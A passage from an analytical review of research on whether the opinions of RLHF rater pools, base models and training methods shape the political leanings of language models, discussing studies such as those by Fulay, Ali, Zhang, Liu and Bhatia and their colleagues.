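| Reward model, by softmax | 55% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Language model after training, β = 0.1 | 88% | 0.97 | 0.57 |

The reward model leans left on the measure that Fulay and colleagues used, but on Elle's measure it is closest to the group that leans right. Strong optimization then reverses the ranking of the groups. Elle's result is therefore compatible with a finished assistant that sounds liberal, and is not evidence that reward models push assistants towards the opinions of the South.

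The questions differed as well. Many Pew questions don't divide people neatly by party, such as one Elle used about whether robots or computers will do the respondent's job within 30 years. Fulay and colleagues used statements that were meant to be partisan, written by a tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the model wrote more natural or persuasive statements for the left, some of the reward gap would reflect the writing. The researchers audited the statements but acknowledge that generated text can introduce biases.

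*EVALUESTEER* (2025) used questions from the World Values Survey but looked at which answers reward models favoured. The models favoured secular answers, more liberal positions on abortion and homosexuality, less emphasis on obedience and lower national pride. Because a liberal lean can also appear on survey questions, the disagreement is more likely to come from Elle's metric than from the questions.

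It's hard to trace any of these leans to a rater pool, partly because people did not supply all the labels. Fulay and colleagues describe their three models as trained on standard human preference data. RAFT's model learned from Anthropic's crowdworkers and OpenAssistant's mostly from human judgements, but UltraRM's training data included UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. Of the three, UltraRM relied most on AI labels and had the strongest left lean. Among Elle's other models, GPT-4 also labelled Starling's data, people labelled Beaver's, and both labelled LLM-Blender's.

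### A left lean from training on facts

The truthfulness models are the more serious challenge to imprinting. Fulay and colleagues trained them from Pythia, a family of open base models, in three sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used four datasets in which the preferred answer was the true one. TruthfulQA (questions that invite common mistakes), FEVER (claims based on Wikipedia) and SciQ (science questions) contain material that people wrote or checked. GPT-4 and Gemini generated the fourth, a list of obvious facts and falsehoods.

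In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model gave left-leaning statements a higher average reward than right-leaning ones, and this gap was usually wider in larger models. The labels did not record political preferences, and a rater's politics could hardly have determined which answer to a science question counted as true.

The researchers tested two explanations for the lean, one of which was that the datasets contained political content after all. They searched for political keywords, checked the matches by hand, and had GPT-3.5 check 1,000 examples from each dataset. About 2% of TruthfulQA was political, as was less than 1% of the other datasets, including 35 items on climate change in SciQ. They removed these items before training, so explicit political content can't explain much of the lean.

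The other explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a reward model could learn to give negations lower scores and appear biased against conservative views. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It leaned much as the neural models did on the generated facts, so style may well explain their lean on that dataset. Its results on the other three datasets showed no clear relationship to the neural models' lean.

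The lean probably comes from some association that the base model learned in pretraining. The new output layer starts with no information about politics, so the lean has to come from how training on facts interacts with what the base model already represents. If left-leaning statements resemble scientific writing in the pretraining text, a reward model that learns to reward scientific claims may reward those statements too. A useful check would be to train the same models with the true and false labels swapped. The lean would reverse if it depends on the labels and stay the same if their content matters little.

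Raters of any politics could therefore move a model to the left by conscientiously rewarding accuracy, without favoring opinions they share. But this explanation doesn't fit the ordinary reward models very well. Across the 15 topics, the correlation between their coefficients and those of the truthfulness models is only about 0.16. On the death penalty, for instance, the ordinary models leaned left and the truthfulness models leaned right. With so few topics and different base models, the comparison can't rule out a shared cause, but something other than accuracy may explain the ordinary models' lean.

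### What reward models inherit from their base models

The best evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models comes from experiments that keep the labels fixed and change the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest rewards to versions of "Love" as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

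Christian and colleagues repeated the test with ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. They used a psychologists' dictionary that sorts words into agency (such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (such as "family" and "friendship"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if the rewards reflect values rather than high scores for certain words regardless of the question.

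The difference was already present in the base models' own probabilities. To show this, the researchers turned the RLHF formula around. If training can turn model 1 into model 2 by means of a reward, that reward must be

r(y) = β · log(P₂(y) / P₁(y)) + a constant

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give answer y. Rare tokens can produce huge ratios even though neither model would ever say them, so the researchers weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. In all 21 comparisons between tuned Gemma and Llama models, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

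They also trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma with identical settings. Some runs used about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Both collections mix labels from people and from models. With Skywork, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more were needed to largely remove the gap, and even that many did not close the gap between Llama and a third base model, Qwen.

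The result is a reason to doubt that a reward model's lean reflects its raters' views, although it comes from one-word answers about agency and communion, and longer answers on political questions may differ. Political questions make up a small share of most preference data, so labels may be even less likely to override the base model's lean on them. Researchers could reduce the problem by fitting several base models to the same labels and looking for the lean they share, though base models trained on similar web text may share a lean that doesn't come from the labels.

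In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), even base models, which have had no preference training, gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though the skew was milder than in chat models. A language model classified the recommendations, so its own political bias could have affected the count.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez, who studied stereotypes rather than opinions, also found signs that reward models inherit leanings from their base models. Among 24 models, those with higher scores on a standard benchmark were better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes, but this association disappeared within families of models built on the same base. The results for gender were less consistent. One reward model favoured sentences with male pronouns, two favoured female ones and two showed no clear preference, even though their training data partly overlapped. The researchers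 suggest that such preferences depend largely on the individual training run. A leaning in one reward model could therefore come from its labels, its base model or chance.

Training can also exaggerate the preferences in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied four reward models trained on Skywork and found that they often relied on stylistic features more heavily than human preferences justified. If the same happens with opinions, a reward model could favor an opinion much more strongly than its raters did.

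### Values and politics in the preference data

Examining the labels themselves avoids the influence of the base model. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, sorted the contents of three datasets into seven categories of human values. Five researchers first classified 6,501 examples from Anthropic's data by hand, then trained a classifier on their decisions. When people checked 500 of its results, 84% were correct. These are some of the shares it found:

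| Dataset | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chosen | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| Anthropic, rejected | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4-LLM | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

The audit provides little evidence about which values raters rewarded. People supplied the preference labels in Anthropic's data and in OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, but Obi and colleagues classified only the first answer to each WebGPT question, whether or not raters had preferred it. In the Alpaca set, GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the audit used only one per instruction, so there was no comparison between answers. The categories also tend to follow the user's request. For example, Obi and colleagues classified a message about robbing a dentist as duty and accountability, and a question about losing ten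 pounds as well-being.

Only Anthropic's data allows a comparison between chosen and rejected answers, and the shares are almost identical. This is consistent with a small difference in values, but the method was unlikely to detect even a large one. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation are the same up to the final reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, so in longer conversations it would usually have stopped before reaching that reply.

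The audit is more useful as a guide to how often contested subjects come up. Roughly 3,000 of its 169,000 or so conversations (1.76%) concern justice and rights. If they were all about one dispute, that could be enough to teach a reward model to favor one side. But the examples range from buying a slave to hitting a dog, and most raters would presumably agree on those.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* counted left- and right-leaning documents in training datasets. In DPO3, a mostly model-labeled preference dataset for the OLMo 3 models, 1.88% of documents leaned left and 0.42% leaned right. That is about 4.5 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with about 2.5 in the Pile, a large pretraining dataset.

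Even so, the ratio doesn't show which way training on the labels would move a model, because it also counts pairs in which both answers lean the same way. If the rejected answers leaned further left than the chosen ones, training could even move the model to the right.

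## Experiments that train models on labels from different rater groups

Researchers can test whether raters change a model's behaviour by training copies of the same model on labels from different groups of people. The copies share the same pretraining, so it can't explain differences between them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with ratings from real people.

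### How 1,095 people rated answers about gender

The researchers recruited 1,095 participants through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each participant rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings.

The answers came from a pool of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs on gender-related topics. Many of the prompts were hostile, such as "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" An open model without safety filtering generated the answers, some with no special instruction and others in the role of a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality.

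Each pair had 3.1 raters on average, and they disagreed in 85.3% of cases. Any difference on a five-point scale counted as disagreement, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random would disagree 96% of the time.

Ali and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. The reference rater was a White, liberal woman in the United States aged 18 to 30. These were the significant differences:

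| Quality | Raters | Compared with | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men | Women | 18% lower |
| Stereotypical bias | Men | Women | 21% lower |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives | Liberals | 27% higher |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives | Liberals | 28% higher |
| Emotional awareness | Black | White | 44% higher |
| Sensitivity | Black | White | 58% higher |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 41% lower |

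These figures are differences in odds, though the paper describes them as differences in the ratings themselves. Differences in odds sound larger than the matching differences in probability. If a liberal had a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a similar conservative would have a 56% chance. The regression included 70 such comparisons. Seven were significant, all with p-values of about 0.01 or less, and chance alone would produce about one p-value that low.

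These results don't show that conservatives preferred conservative answers, but the data could probably be used to test this. The researchers knew each rater's politics and which answers the model had written when told to respond as a Republican voter. Their regression accounts for some instructions producing higher-rated answers than others, but doesn't estimate whether those differences depended on the rater's politics. Estimating that would be a fairly direct test of self-agreement.

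### Differences between the trained models

The researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings. DPO needs pairs of answers, so they treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as the chosen one. They repeated this with "uncensored" versions of seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers.

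| Ratings used for training | Quality trained and scored | Difference in score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.012 to 0.086 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.019 to 0.073 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.057 to −0.013 |

The intervals are calculated from the published p-values. The paper's introduction gives the differences as 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points, but the third uses a different measure. GPT-4o-mini judged emotional awareness as present or absent, so the first two mean that about five more answers in a hundred were judged emotionally aware. It scored toxicity from 0 to 1, so the third means that the average score was 0.034 lower. That could come from slightly less toxic answers throughout or from having a few fewer very toxic answers.

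Ali and colleagues say that the effects were consistent across the seven models. The two differences in emotional awareness are large relative to the effect of training. DPO on emotional-awareness ratings from the full pool raised the score by 0.083 over the untrained models, and the gap between the liberal and conservative versions was more than half that gain. For toxicity, training on the full pool lowered the score by about 0.24, roughly seven times the gender gap.

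The choice of algorithm could matter more than the choice of raters. When the researchers trained on both qualities at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

In all three contrasts, the group that rated more harshly produced the better-scoring model. Conservative and Black raters had given higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberal and White raters, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Men had seen less toxicity than women, and models trained on men's ratings were more toxic. Perhaps a group that rates most answers highly leaves fewer clear differences for the model to learn from.

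Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness by a standard closer to that of White and liberal raters. A model that had learned what conservatives value in an answer might then score lower for giving such answers. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with two human experts' scores on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but the experts may have used the same standard. Asking liberal and conservative raters to judge both sets of answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

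### Why the comparison is less clean than it looks

Each participant saw five answers drawn at random from the pool, so the groups didn't all rate the same answers. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality. If the researchers matched the training sets only by number of ratings, roughly a third of the answers in the Black participants' training set would also have been in the White participants' set. For liberals and conservatives, the overlap would have been a little under half. The models being compared therefore probably learned from different answers as well as from different people.

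The intervals also reflect only variation between models and between test answers. All seven models learned from the same few hundred or few thousand ratings, so a different sample of Black or conservative raters might have produced a different gap. This is more of a concern because agreement within groups was low. For toxicity judgments, Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Training models on two random halves of one group of raters would show how much the models differ when the raters don't differ systematically.

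The paper's supplement offers a partial substitute for that control by reporting each model's score on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test unrelated to emotional awareness. The liberal and conservative versions of a single model differed by up to 2.8 percentage points in either direction, but the average gap across the seven models was only about 0.1 points. The pooled gap of five points looks large beside that average, which is mildly reassuring, although MMLU scores may vary less than scores for emotional awareness. Two of the seven models did no better than guessing on MMLU, so their results may be weak evidence of how a capable assistant would respond to its raters.

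The study can't show whether the labels changed the models' political opinions, because nobody asked the trained models about politics. It provides some evidence on whether differences between rater groups spread beyond the rated quality, which imprinting depends on because so few prompts in ordinary preference data are political. Models trained on liberal and conservative ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.50), although training on the full pool's emotional-awareness ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.15. If the gap between the groups had carried over to toxicity in proportion, the two versions would have differed by about 0.09, which the test probably would have detected.

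### Majority votes and outvoted raters

When several people judge the same answer, a developer has to decide what to do with their disagreements. Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings combined in five ways and measured the change from the untrained models:

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
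| One rating for each answer, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that voting suppresses minority perspectives and weakens training. The experiment only indirectly supports the claim about minority perspectives, because it measured toxicity and not whose ratings were outvoted. With about three raters and five options, there will often be no single most common rating, and the researchers broke ties at random. That may be why majority voting did hardly better than picking one rating at random. Requiring full agreement discarded most of the data.

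Majority voting could still strengthen the imprint of raters' opinions on a model. In the earlier voting-age example, 59.2% of individual labels favoured 16. If three independent raters judged every pair and the developer kept only the majority's choice, 63.7% of the labels would favour 16. Keeping only unanimous pairs would raise this to 75.4%. At a beta of 0.1, majority voting makes little further difference, raising the share of answers favouring 16 from 97.7% to 99.6%. It matters more under weak optimization, where training would otherwise reproduce roughly the raters' split. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so it usually could not take a majority vote.

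In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) opposes combining preferences by either averaging or voting because she thinks both suppress minority views. She proposes learning each user's preferences separately. That would reduce the influence of a distant rater pool, but on political questions the model could echo each user's opinions instead of the raters'. She acknowledges the risk of filter bubbles and proposes limits on personalization.

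*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) reports an extreme case of a model trained on pooled labels failing a minority. Ordinary DPO predicted minority workers' preferences with 25% accuracy, while a version that learned about each worker reached 90% for both groups. Accuracy that far below chance means the two groups mostly wanted opposite things. The result doesn't show how often raters disagree this directly.

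### When the answers leave raters little to choose between

Even strongly partisan raters can't teach a model much if all the answers they compare take the same side. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, using two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, and the second from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

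Zhang and colleagues first had YouGov recruit 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). The participants chose between four answers to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations or help with writing. Two of the answers represented opposite ends of a dimension, the third took a balanced position, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. People's choices varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was similar across all five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries were similar because the prompts weren't political. If so, hiring raters in a different country might change a model's everyday answers less than one would guess from national surveys.

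The researchers then collected answers in English from 21 language models, nearly all of which leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. These answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people, though I think that figure needs a qualification.

The calculation leaves out every case where a participant chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Many of the people the models supposedly fail to match therefore often picked a typical model answer when one was offered.

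For the training experiment, Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM. GPT-4o took the place of the raters and always chose the answer that best expressed one given value. It therefore acted like a pool in which everybody holds the same view and follows it on every label. The researchers varied only where the answers came from. The table shows how often the same judge thought that a small Llama model expressed the value better after SFT and DPO than before, with 50% meaning no change:

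| Value that the labels favoured | Answers from one model | PRISM's own answers, from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Labels that always favoured tradition had no visible effect when the answers were sampled from one model in the usual way. To get more variety, the researchers asked Llama to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. On the everyday prompts, this raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

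Stronger optimization did not solve the problem. When the researchers used GRPO to train models towards traditional or survival values on the less varied answers, the models tended to collapse into refusals. With PRISM's own answers and a low beta, some replied "no" to almost everything. Under the formulas for an ideal policy, a low beta amplifies a weak preference, but here it often produced a useless model.

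GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how human raters would have behaved. It does suggest that ordinary sampling may prevent much of the influence that raters would otherwise have on a model. Ali and colleagues had their model write from several standpoints, which may have made a difference between rater groups easier to find.

### Splitting PRISM and Community Alignment by rater

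PRISM records which participant gave each rating, so researchers can divide its labels by country or demographic group. However, the participants wrote their own prompts, so a model trained on Chilean labels would also be trained on different questions and answers from one trained on Canadian labels. It might also learn to match its answers to the user's views.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) comes closer than Ali and colleagues to measuring opinions after training. It trains reward models on PRISM labels from seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. It then tests each reward model on international survey questions, checking whether it gives higher rewards to the answers that people in that country chose more often. A good match alone could come from the base model, so evidence of imprinting would require, for example, that Chile's reward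 model match Chilean opinion better than the other countries' reward models do. The test also covers only the reward models, whose leanings may not carry over to the finished assistant.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares training on all of PRISM's raters, on a subset representative of the United States, and on a panel chosen by sortition, a lottery designed to produce a representative group. According to the paper, different training data can change a model by different amounts even when the number of training steps is the same. In any comparison between rater groups, the model trained on the more consistent group's labels may therefore change more, even if both groups have the same opinions.

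Labels from a broad pool may also be hard to learn from. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on pooled PRISM labels from 1,113 participants correctly predicted the choices of 278 other participants 64% of the time. The errors could come from differences of opinion between groups, but also from inconsistency, personal taste and the reward model's limitations.

Survey answers express a group's opinions more directly than ratings of chatbot answers do. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) used survey answers to fit language models to the opinions of 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, and outperformed the best alternative methods by an average of 7.1% for the demographic groups and 8.4% for the countries. This shows that a model can learn a group's opinions from data that states them, but not that the group would have conveyed those opinions by rating chatbot answers.

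After their experiments, Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment, a dataset that would support a better test with real raters. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and the first set of answers to each prompt included three that Llama had written to represent different values. Researchers could therefore train two models on the same prompts and answers, but with labels from different groups, then ask both models survey questions.

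Dividing the raters by their own answers to those questions would give the clearest result, but dividing them by demographic group might be enough. In the earlier example, 54.6% of younger raters' labels and 45.4% of older raters' labels favoured a voting age of 16. At a beta of 0.1, a model that initially favoured 16 in half its answers would do so in about 86% after training on the younger group's labels, and in about 14% after training on the older group's. Each group would need to provide several hundred labels on the question.

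## Experiments that vary the mix of opinions and the training stage

When human raters supply the labels, nobody knows exactly how many reflect an opinion. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using survey answers instead of raters and setting the mix of opinions themselves.

### Eleven mixtures and five training paths

The researchers kept only OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide college graduates from people who went no further than high school, and 104 that divide evangelical Protestants from everyone else. The researchers used half of each set for training and the other half only for testing. They reworded every training question in 25 ways, so the party training set had 2,500 examples.

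Each dataset came in eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. How the mixture entered training depended on the method. With party data that was 60% Democratic, it worked like this:

- In SFT, the model imitated the Democratic answer in 60% of the examples and the Republican answer in the rest.
- In DPO, every example contained both answers, and the Democratic one counted as the chosen answer in 60% of them.
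- In GRPO, which learns from differences in reward, the model answered each question eight times. The reward went to the Democratic answer with a probability of 60% and to the Republican answer otherwise.

The researchers used three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Before training, the models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so every training path had to start with SFT to teach them the format. Some models stopped there, while others went on to DPO, to GRPO, or to both in either order. Every stage except the last used an even mixture, so that any lean would come from the last stage.

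The agreement score is the number of a model's answers that match one group, divided by the number that match either group. Suppose a model trained on the 60% mixture answers 100 questions, giving the Democratic answer to 72, the Republican answer to 26, and some other answer to 2. Its agreement with Democrats is 72/98, or 73.5%. The amplification score is how much further the agreement score is from 50% than the training mixture was. Here the distances are 23.5 and 10 percentage points, so the amplification score is 13.5 points.

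The published amplification scores are averages over the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. On that average, a model that always gave the answer of the larger side would score +25, a model that reproduced every mixture exactly would score 0, and a model that split evenly whatever the data contained would score −25. The next table averages the scores again, over the three models and the three pairs of groups:

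| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On the covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path showed amplification. The exception was Qwen on the education questions after SFT, GRPO and DPO (−5.7). Liu and colleagues found the same general pattern with other random seeds, with other prompt wordings, and with models that had already been instruction-tuned.

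### How much of the amplification is real

The odds rule predicts much more amplification than the experiment produced. At the beta of 0.1 that the researchers used for DPO, a model trained on labels that favour the Democratic answer 60% of the time should give that answer a probability of about 98%. After DPO on this mixture, Llama's agreement with Democrats was only 75%. Chance could account for some of the shortfall. Each question had 25 labels, and if the researchers assigned them at random, about 15% of the questions would have had more Republican labels than Democratic ones. Training also lasted only three passes through the data, which may not have been enough to reach the optimum.

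A bigger concern is that the agreement score counts only a model's most probable answer. Suppose 60% of the training answers are Democratic and SFT reproduces that mixture exactly, so the model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question. Its most probable answer is then always the Democratic one, and its agreement score is 100%. A model that had amplified the mixture as far as possible would get the same score.

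This probably happened to some extent with SFT. Liu and colleagues measured how confident the models were, on a scale from 0 (equal probability on every option) to 1 (certainty). After SFT on an even mixture, average confidence was below 0.25, so the models were spreading their probability across the options. Average confidence was about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and over 0.9 when GRPO followed DPO.

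The researchers repeated the analysis with a score based on full answer distributions. Amplification fell on all five paths, most for SFT, but remained positive. This is some reassurance that the amplification is real, though the new score can exaggerate it too. The score compares the model's distance from the Democrats' survey answers with its distance from the Republicans', relative to the distance between the two groups. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an option, and a model gives it 60% after training on a 60–40 mixture. The model has only reproduced its training data, but it gets the maximum score because it favors the option more than Democrats do. Liu and colleagues say that the two parties' answer distributions are in fact similar on many of their questions.

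Reporting the average probability that a model gives to each side's answer would be simpler. Until someone does, the evidence for real amplification is better for DPO than for SFT, because the models were much more certain after DPO.

A model can learn from opinions without amplifying them. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the full distribution of survey answers to each OpinionQA question instead of on single answers. The average distance between the model's distribution and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and to 0.13 on unseen questions. Without this training, adjusting how evenly the model spread its probability, with one setting for all questions, reduced the distance to 0.17. So a good part of the original mismatch came from overconfidence. SFT can also teach a model how divided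 people are if the data contain that information, but preference labels usually lack it because most comparisons have one rater.

### Why GRPO amplified less

Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO gets no training signal when a model keeps giving the same answer, because every answer then earns the same reward. Suppose that after DPO a model gives one option a probability of 95%. At the sampling setting the researchers used, all eight of its answers would be the same about 89% of the time. DPO avoids this problem because its data already contain both answers. This would explain why DPO followed by GRPO amplified so little and the reverse order amplified a lot.

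The researchers also ran versions in which the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 supplied 60 to 120 words of reasoning in support of each answer. Models trained on more Democratic data still sided with Democrats more often, but their agreement closely followed the mixture, with little or no amplification. Perhaps writing a paragraph for one side commits the model to that side, and different questions lead it to write for different sides in roughly the proportions it saw in training. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so these milder results may be a better guide to their behavior.

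### Opinions on questions the training left out

Raters see few political questions, so the test questions that never appeared in training matter most for imprinting. All five paths have negative scores on these questions, and Liu and colleagues describe the shift as smaller. Most of the shift happened as the mixture went from 30% to 70%, and more extreme mixtures added little.

But the shift can be large even when the amplification score is negative. The uneven mixtures averaged 25 points from an even split. On the questions left out of training, the models' answers leaned in the same direction by about 22 points for party, 20 for religion and 10 for education. Partisan answers to 100 questions therefore carried over almost in full to 100 other questions. That makes sense if party ties opinions together more tightly than education does. Someone who knows a person's view on guns can make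 a decent guess at their view on immigration, and a language model has been trained on enough political argument to make the same guess.

This is the clearest evidence so far that opinions can generalize beyond the labelled questions. However, it covers only short answers to one pollster's questions, in the same format for training and testing. A preference for one side's essays might not carry over to other subjects as easily.

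### Undoing an earlier lean

A company worried about its rater pool might recruit a balanced one and continue training the same model. Liu and colleagues tested whether this would work by further training Llama models that already leaned to one side politically. The table shows the results for a model that had learned only Republican answers. "Neutral" means an agreement score between 40% and 60%.

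| Democratic share of the new data | Second round of SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Neutral | Republican | Republican |
| 60% | Democratic | Republican | Republican |
| 70% | Democratic | Neutral | Republican |
| 80% | Democratic | Democratic | Republican |
| 100% | Democratic | Democratic | Republican |

A second round of SFT replaced the old lean with the mixture in the new data. DPO on balanced data barely changed the lean, as the odds rule predicts for evenly divided labels. The rule also roughly predicts the share of Democratic labels at which the lean flips. If the Republican model gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.1%, labels that were 60% Democratic would raise this to about 5%, and labels that were 70% Democratic would raise it to 83%.

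GRPO failed completely in this case, presumably because a model that never gives a Democratic answer never receives the reward for one. Combining DPO and GRPO was also unreliable. When DPO came before GRPO, four of the eleven Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models never reached an even split under any final mixture.

Some of the contrast may come from the settings, because the researchers used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO. But to the extent that the result holds, a company that switched to balanced raters and kept using DPO would retain most of the lean it was trying to remove.

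Later training can also hide a political lean that a model learned earlier. Liu and colleagues took models that had learned to give Republican answers during SFT and Democratic answers during a second stage. When they halved the second stage's changes to the models' weights, an average of 59% of the Democratic answers switched to Republican ones. When both stages had taught the same lean, halving the second stage's changes switched at most 1% of answers. Two models with identical survey results may therefore respond quite differently to further training, depending on what they learned first.

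### Transfer to models that never saw the opinions

Developers often use distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leans, such as one that agreed with Democrats 72% of the time and another that agreed 26% of the time. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets unrelated to opinion surveys: WinoGrande (fill-in-the-blank sentence puzzles), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models then learned only from those answers.

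When the researchers asked the students for their opinions, those with more Democratic teachers agreed more with Democrats than those with more Republican teachers did. The average gap was in the expected direction for every training path, pair of groups, student model and set of questions. Comparing two students of the same kind cancels out any lean they started with.

It is unclear how mathematics answers could carry a party preference. With WinoGrande, students might have picked up a habit of choosing a certain option number, which would then affect their survey answers. That can't explain the GSM8K result, because those teachers wrote out solutions. Even so, the experiments suggest that a rater pool's opinions could reach models whose developers never hired those raters. Screening the teacher's answers for political content wouldn't prevent this, because the answers contain none.

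### How supervised fine-tuning sets a model's stances

The main challenge to imprinting comes from *Value Drifts* (2025), in which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked models through ordinary training. They argue that SFT settles most of a model's stances and that preference labels rarely change them afterwards.

Their method is closer to normal use than a multiple-choice survey. They selected 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and had each model answer every question five times. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. The researchers agreed with its labels on 92% of a sample of 100. They repeated the test at many points during training, which showed how far and how soon a model's stances moved.

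The researchers first trained Llama and Qwen base models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one of two public datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that text-davinci-003 generated, starting from 175 examples written by people. On immigration, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers from the smaller Llama model by 38 percentage points, and most of this change came within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point but support for immigration by 15 points.

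These changes reflect what the datasets contain. On the topics tested, 72.3% of the WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals of some sort and 38% were balanced discussions.

This is good evidence that SFT matters, but it doesn't rule out the influence of raters. Models that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback wrote the answers in both datasets. A model trained on Alpaca imitates text-davinci-003, whose survey answers were closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. The opinions of OpenAI's raters may therefore have entered the new model through SFT, along with the company's policy on what to refuse.

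### What UltraFeedback changed

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They compared three methods: PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers traditionally use for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that does without a starting model to compare against. The table gives the changes for UltraFeedback in percentage points:

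| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| Abortion | DPO | +7 | −13 | +6 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +11 | −10 | 0 |
| Immigration | PPO | +11 | −10 | 0 |
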